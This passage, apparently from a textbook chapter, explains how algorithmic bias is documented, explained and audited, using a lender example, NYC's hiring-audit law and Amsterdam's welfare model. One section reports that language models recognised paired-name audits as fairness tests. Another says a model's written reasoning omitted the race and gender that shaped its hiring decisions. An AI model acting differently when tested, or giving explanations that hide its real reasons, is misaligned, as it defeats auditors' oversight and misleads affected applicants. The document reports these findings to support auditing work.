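The entry on combined groups is easy to leave out, but without it a reader could not tell whether the model treats people with particular combinations of attributes badly. The entry on evaluation data indicates that the error rates may not hold for all applicants. Each entry gives an outsider a specific question to ask, though neither fixes anything.

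### How complete the documents are

Most public evidence on model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched 461,181 cards from July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias and similar subjects. Only 14% had one, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the template's request for information in place. That leaves 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, that described risks, and many of those had copied their text from other cards.

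*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the newest large count, covers a more select set of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The study's software could fill in the basic required fields for every model, but information on limitations and responsible use was often missing. The software may have overlooked information that developers put in unusual places.

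Documentation appears much better in small samples of better-known models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a discussion of bias and fairness in about 60 of 100 cards, though it was often superficial. The share of cards that mention limitations therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers chose the models and whether they counted empty headings.

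Data sets have a different weakness, because their documentation often leaves out how the data were collected and processed. *CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 papers that introduce data sets for 30 kinds of information and found 64% of it on average. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% said when the creators collected the data, or how they handled missing values. A general paragraph on limitations is easier to write than a record of these details, but a reader would need that record to trace a disparity. For example, if the lender's data came from a recession that hit group B's employers hardest, a reader would need the collection dates to suspect it.

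Developers may have some reason to document their models better. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate correlation with higher weekly downloads. But a complete card can still be wrong, and none of these studies checked whether the cards were accurate. The studies also cover mostly public models, so they reveal little about the private documents of banks or employers.

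Formal vocabularies make documents easier for software to search. Croissant, the format behind *CroissantMiner*, has standard fields for limitations, missing data and other aspects of responsible use. A program could use these to list every data set without collection dates. Recording whether an imbalance is an error or a fact about the world is harder in such a format. In 2020, Ntoutsi and colleagues found that existing formal languages were not designed to make that distinction.

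### Explaining one decision

A model card describes a model's overall behaviour, but a refused applicant usually wants to know the reasons for one decision. *Local explanations* are meant to provide those reasons. The lender's model from the causal analysis starts with an 18% chance of approval and adds 50 percentage points for a high income, 10 for living in the north and 4 for belonging to group A. An outsider who can only submit records and see the results would not know these numbers.

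LIME, a method from 2016, estimates them for one applicant at a time:

1. Create many altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum of a few features, to the results.

The simple model *g* is the one that minimises this total over the copies *z*, usually with an extra penalty for using many features:

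Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here *f* is the lender's model and *w*(*z*) is the weight of each copy. For this lender, *g* would be close to the true figures of 50, 10 and 4. In a more complicated model, extra income might matter a lot for someone near the threshold and not at all for a millionaire. LIME would then describe only how the model treats people similar to the applicant.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between one person's score and the average score among that person's features. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature causes:

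φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of features already revealed when feature *i* appears, and *v* is the model's average score given the revealed features.

When features interact, the order in which they are revealed affects how much each one adds to the prediction. Suppose a model approves only people who have a high income and live in the north. Half of applicants meet each condition, independently, so the model approves 25%. For someone who meets both, revealing income first raises the chance of approval from 25% to 50%, and revealing district then raises it to 100%. In the other order, district adds 25 points and income adds 50. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 37.5 points.

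In the lender's model each feature adds a fixed amount, so the order makes no difference. For a low-income applicant from group B who lives in the south, the values are:

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average chance of approval | 52 |
| Low income | −26 |
| Lives in the south | −5.6 |
| Belongs to group B | −2.4 |
| This applicant's chance of approval | 18 |

The table shows that the model uses group directly and also uses district, but it can't show that district is a proxy for group. To establish that, the lender needs the earlier checks, which found that district predicts group membership well but does not predict repayment within either group.

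A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision, such as earning $4,000 more. Despite the name, it involves no causal model and is separate from counterfactual fairness. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use these explanations to measure a group's *burden*, the average size of the change its refused members need. If refused applicants need to earn $4,000 more on average in group A and $9,000 more in group B, refusal is harder to overcome in group B, even if both groups have the same approval rate.

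### Predicting the group from the explanations

Explanations can also reveal differences that cancel out in the results. Suppose a new model starts with a 30% chance of approval and adds 20 percentage points for living in the north and 20 for belonging to a certain credit union. As before, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north. In contrast, 20% of group A and 80% of group B belong to the credit union, and within each group membership is unrelated to district.

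| Average contribution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| District | +4.8 points | −7.2 points |
| Credit union | −4.8 points | +7.2 points |
| Average chance of approval | 50% | 50% |

Even the spread of scores is the same across the groups. In each group, 16% of people have a 30% chance of approval, 68% have a 50% chance and 16% have a 70% chance. A test of demographic parity would find no difference between the groups.

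The method in Ferrara's thesis, described earlier, would detect the difference. It measures the contributions with Shapley values, and its second model, the *Equal Treatment Inspector*, predicts each person's group from them. Here the best inspector would guess group B for people with a negative value for district and a positive one for the credit union, and group A for everyone else. It would be right for 832 of the 1,000 borrowers (83%), compared with 60% for always guessing group A. On 300 records held out from training, always guessing group A would usually be right 54% to 66% of the time, so 83% would be well beyond chance.

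The thesis treats such a result as proof of unequal treatment, but it defines equal treatment strictly, requiring that a model's reasoning not depend on group even indirectly. In the example, the model applies the same rule to everyone, and the inspector succeeds because the features behind the decisions differ between groups. It would also succeed if those features were income and savings, which a lender has better reasons to use. Passing is hard because a model that passes with a perfect inspector must also satisfy demographic parity. A person's score is the overall average plus their Shapley values, so if those values contain no information about group, neither does the score. A failed test is best read as a reason to find out which features revealed group and whether the lender can justify using them.

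### How explanations mislead

Different methods can explain the same decision differently. Krishna and colleagues (2022) documented this for popular methods, and even two versions of Shapley values can disagree. The earlier model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Its average approval rate is 56%, so the Shapley values for a refused applicant from group B must add up to −56 points.

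| How the calculation fills in unrevealed features | District | Group |
|---|---|---|
| With values from all borrowers at random | −56 | 0 |
| With values from borrowers who share the revealed features | −38 | −18 |

The top row describes the model's calculation, which never uses group. The bottom row attributes part of the result to group because knowing that someone belongs to group B makes it likely that they live in the south. Both are correct answers to different questions. A lender accused of discrimination would prefer the top row. Bordt and colleagues (2022) warn about this kind of choice when the organisation explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests.

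An explanation may also be more accurate for one group than another. LIME's simple model only imitates the original, and its *fidelity* is how accurately it does so. If an imitation matches the lender's decisions for 95% of group A and 80% of group B, its overall fidelity is 89%, but one in five explanations for group B concerns a decision that the model did not make. Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) found gaps of this kind for both LIME and SHAP, a widely used method for calculating Shapley values. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe comparing groups on fidelity and on stability (whether similar people get similar explanations), but they recommend no single remedy.

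Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. Some of LIME's altered copies will be unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A dishonest lender could program its system to recognise such records and judge them by income alone, while still using group to judge real applicants. LIME's explanations would then leave out group. A language model's explanations can be misleading even when nobody intends it. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decisions changed with a candidate's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

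These problems are serious if people treat an explanation as proof, but less so if they use it to decide what to test. If Shapley values suggest that an applicant's group affects the model's decisions, the lender can check by resubmitting real applications with only the recorded group changed. An outside investigator can choose the explanation method so that the model's owner cannot pick the most flattering one. The investigator can also check how closely the explanations match the model's behavior for each group.

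A more radical option is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Ntoutsi and colleagues list several kinds, including short sets of rules, small decision trees and scoring systems with a few whole-number weights. The lender could publish its model as a table of points, and anyone could see the 4 points for group A. Because the table would be the model itself, it couldn't misrepresent how the model works. According to the survey, such models can come close to the accuracy of opaque ones, while Fragkathoulas and colleagues caution that they may lose accuracy on complex patterns. A lender with a table of records may find the loss small enough to accept, and can measure it before deciding. But a readable model can still use a proxy. The table would show 10 points for living in the north without showing that most people there belong to group A.

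### Explaining the data behind the decision

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only what the model did with the data. The applicant above lost 26 points for a low income, but studying the model would not reveal why incomes are lower in group B. A claim that employers are responsible needs outside evidence, and a Causal Card could list the claim's assumptions.

Datasheets record whether a data set identifies groups such as races. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli and colleagues argue that readers also need to know who chose the categories and how workers decided which one fitted each person. They would extend documentation to the conditions in which the data were produced, including what the client wanted and whether workers could question the instructions. They also reject the usual division between data creators and data users, because companies often commission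 data to their own specifications.

Clients often regard this information as a trade secret, documentation takes time that nobody wants to pay for, and workers who could lose their jobs have little reason to write down their doubts. Without this documentation, though, the lender's mistake about family transfers could go undetected by every other check in this section. The Shapley values would correctly show that an applicant lost points for high debts, and the model card could be complete, but only the instruction sheet would show that money sent to relatives had been counted as debt.

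## Audits of systems in use

The lender writes its own model card and picks its own explanation method, so applicants and regulators have reason to want an independent check. An audit can provide one, though its result depends on choices at every step. An audit of the lender might go like this:

1. **Scope.** The auditor decides whether to examine the repayment model alone or the whole process, including the fraud check and the loan officers who can overrule both.
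2. **Standard.** The auditor states what counts as a failure, such as an approval rate for one group below 80% of the other's.
3. **Access.** The lender agrees to hand over past decisions, to let the auditor submit test applications, or to open its data and code.
4. **Sample.** The auditor chooses a period, a set of branches and a way to find out which group each applicant belongs to.
5. **Test.** The auditor calculates the disparities and how far chance could explain them.
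6. **Report.** Someone decides who may read the results and in how much detail.
7. **Consequence.** The lender changes the model, defends it or pays a fine, or nothing happens.

In the running example of 1,000 loans, whether the lender passes an audit depends only on the standard applied. The lender fails the 80% rule, with a ratio of 0.67, but passes a test of equality of opportunity because it approves 80% of repayers in both groups.

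### What each kind of access reveals

| The auditor can | What this reveals about the lender | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| See past decisions, features and groups | A 20-point gap in approvals, and how much of it remains among similar people | Whether the model uses group or something related to it |
| Submit applications and see the results | Changing only the recorded group from B to A raises the chance of approval by 4 points | Faults in the label, and gaps that arise because real applicants differ |
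| Inspect the data, code and training records | How the lender defined default, which branch reported late payments more strictly, and what a different label would change | Why the groups' incomes and neighbourhoods differ |

Obermeyer and colleagues needed the hospital software's inputs, scores and label to trace its fault to the use of cost as a measure of need. Testing the software on pairs of patients who differed only in race would not have revealed the fault, because the software did not use race as an input.

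Full access also lets an auditor confirm that the lender is using the same model it submitted for testing. But the auditor sees only what the lender recorded, and can't review the instructions for labelling bank statements if nobody kept them.

### Testing a ranking from outside

An auditor who has only past decisions can compare people who share the features that should affect the decision. In the lender's causal example, the approval gap is 20 percentage points overall, 10 among people with the same income, and 4 among people with the same income and district.

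Exact matches become rare when there are many features. A test called CONDOR, from one of the papers in Ferrara's thesis, handles this problem for rankings, such as a list of job applicants from best to worst:

1. Calculate how similar each pair of people is in task-relevant features, in group and in rank.
2. Remove from the group and rank similarities whatever the task-relevant features can predict.
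3. Measure how closely the two remainders are related.
4. Invent 1,000 sets of group labels that depend only on the task-relevant features, and repeat the measurement for each. If no more than 5% of them score as high as the real labels, report that the ranking still depends on group.

The measure in the third step is *distance correlation*, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones:

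score = dCov(r, z) / √(dVar(r) × dVar(z))

Here *r* and *z* are the remainders for rank and group, dCov is how much they vary together, and dVar is how much each varies by itself. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The auditor then adds an ordinary test of whether rank and group are related at all:

| Related overall? | Related after allowing for features? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Group has no influence |
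| Yes | No | Group has an indirect influence, through the features |
| Yes | Yes | Group has a direct influence |
| No | Yes | Impossible |

The conclusion in the last row is too strong, because opposite effects can cancel out. A lender that gave group B extra points to make up for lower incomes could produce a ranking that is unrelated to group overall but depends on group among people with equal incomes. The conclusion in the third row also depends on the auditor having data on every legitimate feature the ranking used. If the lender considered savings and the auditor has no data on them, a difference in savings between the groups will look like direct influence.

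In most of the experiments, the researchers built the rankings themselves, so they knew how much weight group membership had. On artificial data for 1,000 people, CONDOR reliably detected direct influence. When the researchers replaced group membership with random noise in real data, CONDOR correctly found no influence, while two of the three rival methods reported a link. But in rankings built from the COMPAS data, CONDOR reported no influence until group membership had about half the weight in the score. The researchers consider this correct because the influence was small, but an auditor might reasonably call it a miss. In the final test, the researchers used outcomes recorded in five public data sets as the rankings, so CONDOR's performance on a company's own ranking is still unknown.

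### Paired applications

An auditor who can submit applications can invent similar applicants instead of finding them. In one experiment, researchers sent US employers more than 83,000 job applications, and distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the same design to test 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real job postings and created 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. They asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

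Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

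None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and most of the 13 favoured women. Gao, Jiang and Yan describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the models they tested dates from before 2024.

The result also depends on what the auditor asks for, so an employer that tests only invitations to interview could miss a difference in salary estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that signalled different combinations of gender and ethnic group. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic".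 When both versions had the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

### Reasons as well as decisions

A lender's reasons for a refusal can also differ between groups. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started with real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each application and replaced two facts about the neighbourhood, its share of minority residents and its relative income, with those of a mostly White area nearby that had a similar relative income. Four small open models judged all 8,373 pairs.

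Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic areas in New York State but 34.0% of the copies. Mistral-7B made almost the same decisions for both versions, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little wrong. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the version from the minority area, which would leave that applicant with more to fix before applying again. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

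The prompts stated each area's share of minority residents, which a lender has no obvious reason to do. The study is therefore stronger evidence that including this information is dangerous than that mortgage lenders' systems discriminate. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Paired applications are easy to recognise as a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, sets of four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave all four candidates the same rank every time, so the test could not reveal a preference. The ties may reflect the identical content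 rather than an attempt to look fair, because the models also ranked candidates equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications and rotating the names, so that each race had strong and weak applications equally often. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time. The test covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with three ways of asking the question. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

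A result like this is informative only if the audit could have found a bias. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the medical rankings. Their method measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large biases in these tasks but only weak evidence against small ones. Being listed first also improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which is at least about as large as any effect of race or gender in the rankings. An auditor who always listed one group first could therefore mistake the effect of order for a bias in favor of that group.

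The owner of a system can also cheat an audit. A lender, for example, could recognise a batch of test applications by their shared internet address and send them to a fairer model. To catch this, an auditor can spread the tests over time and compare the results with a sample of real decisions.

### New York City's mandatory audits

The best evidence on compulsory audits comes from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

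The auditor calculates a *selection rate* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the *impact ratio*, which is compared with 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law also doesn't require auditors to calculate ratios for age or disability.

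For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use a different threshold. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them come from one group, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can stay outside the law by making sure managers play the main part in decisions.

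For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits from 31 organisations, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Even the better ratios are doubtful, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 people in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, a ratio of 0.9, but another 100 applicants did not state their group. If they all belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.45. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.45. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the missing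 applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

The choice of data caused further problems. An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit containing few or none of its own decisions. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data. One audit used randomly generated scores for invented applicants, which provide no information about the tool. Owners and auditors can also choose the most flattering records, which critics call "discrimination-hacking".

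Companies nonetheless presented the results as proof of fairness. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on the race or sex of most applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The city's enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the responsible agency. The agency examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations,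 which included written procedures and staff training. It also agreed to interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. As of January 2026, the law was still in force, and DLA Piper was advising employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act places duties on *providers*, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit assessment.

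These checks often need information that European data protection law restricts, such as ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a of the AI Act permits providers of high-risk systems to use it when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Providers must have safeguards, and may use this information only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). The Act previously had a similar exception in Article 10(5), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as an extension of the legal basis for such work. Sex and age are not specially protected, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

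The permission in Article 4a took effect well before the requirements for high-risk systems will. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the article and postponed the requirements, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates for the requirements as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the lender's model, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. In the meantime, the lender must still obey existing laws on discrimination and data protection.

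### US law and the Workday case

In April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and people who believe a system has harmed them can still sue.

The most important such case is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a company that sells applicant-screening software. According to Gao, Jiang and Yan, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true. Lawsuits like this can give outsiders much better access than most audits, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. They can also cover characteristics that mandatory audits leave out, such as age, which New York City's law does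 not require audits to cover.

Some state lawmakers want to make such suits easier. Fisher Phillips describes New York State bills that would let applicants and employees sue the developers and vendors of hiring tools as well as the employers that use them. The bills would also cover tools that do not play the main part in a decision, which the city's law leaves out.

### Monitoring after release

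An audit describes a system at one time, but the lender may retrain its model a month later, or its applicants may change. The EU AI Act therefore also provides for *post-market monitoring*, which covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience of a system in use so that it can correct problems immediately (definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

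The lender can notice a problem sooner with some measures than with others. It knows its approval rates at once, but it may have to wait years to learn who repaid, and it never learns this for people it refused. Approval rates are uncertain over short periods. If 50 people from each group apply every month, and the true rates are 60% and 40%, the monthly gap has a margin of error of about 19 points. Over a year the margin falls to 5.5 points. The lender could detect smaller changes sooner by resubmitting the same set of test applications after every update, since any difference in the results would come from the model.

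Outsiders need to know which version of a tool each report covers. Gerchick and colleagues found both the 2023 and 2024 editions of only 13 of the 25 reports from the law's first year. When they compared the two editions, they often could not tell whether a change in the ratios came from the tool, the applicants or the choice of data, because the reports did not identify the tool's version. Some employers had also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

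### What audits have changed

Despite these weaknesses, some audits have led to improvements, such as the better label for the hospital software and the more balanced sets of test images that followed *Gender Shades*. The Comptroller's review of New York City's law had a weaker result, promises of better enforcement.

Published audits may also have led developers to reduce bias in language models. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's tests, OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no detectable gap in 2026. The study cannot confirm that audits caused this change, because it did not examine how the developers trained the models.

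Unlike New York City's audits, the hospital audit identified a specific part of the system, the label, that the manufacturer could replace. An employer can learn from an impact ratio of 0.7 that a tool selects one group less often than another, but not whether to change the label, the features or the threshold, or whether the tool measures anything useful about the job.

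## A case that used all three: Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Staff measured the model's biases, corrected its training data, chose a type of model that people could read and invited outsiders to review it. The city then tried it on real applicants and abandoned it.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, studied the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account, and most of the measurements come from Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

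### The process it was meant to replace

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator.

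The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that overpayments can lead to debt because people must pay them back.

Officials also knew how badly such systems had gone wrong elsewhere. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

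### Labels, features and model

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The records covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate, an example of the selective labels described earlier. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

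Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could act as proxies for ethnic group. They knew that some of the remaining features might be proxies too.

They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

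### The first disparities

The city tested the model in May 2022. As with COMPAS, a positive decision here is a burden, and a false positive is a person whom the model flags without good reason. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
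| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose the second, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

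The chosen measure understated the disparity among people who had done nothing wrong. The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the city had equalised the false positive shares at 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

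The city also measured the biases of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a process. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to investigate Dutch nationals and women without good reason.

### Reweighing by nationality

The team then used reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, the team gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for applicants who had not warranted investigation. In tests, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

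The correction covered only nationality, and men were still wrongly flagged more often than women. Parents who cared for children full time already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighing widened that gap, which the city had not checked for. After reweighing, the share of flags that were wrong also differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

Bias can be reduced on one measure without increasing it on another, although Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which this is impossible. If the city had cancelled a random 22.5% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, their flag rate would have fallen to 41%, their false positive share to 13.7% and their false positive rate to 34%. The share of their flags that were wrong would have stayed at 33.3%. Three gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed and none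 would have widened, but the city would have missed more applications that warranted investigation.

### Approval from reviewers, refusal from claimants

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also completed privacy and human rights impact assessments. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, described the safeguards: the model only advised, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision.

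The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had refused to support the model before the first bias tests. In March 2022, after three meetings with the team, it advised the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to the lack of democratic control and to variables such as year of birth. The team removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

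Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected to the correction. He warned that reweighing by nationality would not protect people with particular combinations of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. Elected city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin.

### The pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

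| | Nationality of people more often wrongly flagged | Sex of people more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighed model in tests | Almost no gap | Men |
| Reweighed model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one.

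The threshold was probably part of the reason. The model had learned from data in which about half of the cases were positive. If the true rate among applicants was 7%, and nothing else differed from the training data, an application that scored 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of warranting investigation. The city could have raised the threshold. However, Lighthouse Reports notes that the mistake does not readily explain why the bias changed direction.

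Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or 22% more. The gap would be 2.25 percentage points, give or take 3.1. If it had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, also 22% more, the gap would be 6.6 points, give or take 4.6, which is hard to explain by chance. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

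openresearch.amsterdam gives a kinder account of the pilot, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is better documented, since they published their code and the totals behind it. But both accounts agree on the point that decided the matter. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

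Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What each family contributed

Work on understanding bias gave Amsterdam its most useful comparison, between the model and the city's caseworkers. It was much less useful for finding bias in the labels. The city knew that past investigators might have judged some groups more harshly, but it could not detect this by comparing error rates, because the same kind of judgement decided what counted as an error.

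Mitigation worked as the team intended in tests. But reweighing depends on the relationship between group and label in the training records, and the pilot applicants differed greatly from those records. The team had no evidence before the pilot that the correction would work for these applicants.

Accounting did the most to expose the failure. The readable model let outsiders see how each feature affected a score, but they needed outcomes from the pilot to see which groups it wrongly flagged more often in live use. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests, and officials ran them and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind that Lighthouse knows of. It required trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce its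 own earlier split between training and test data. The formal reviews contributed less, because every professional reviewer approved the system before it failed, and the one body that rejected it could not stop it.

### Did the safeguards work?

The argument for the safeguards is that the city required the model to be unbiased and to outperform caseworkers in the pilot, and dropped it when it failed both tests. Few of the governments in earlier scandals had checked at all. But the decision was also political. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

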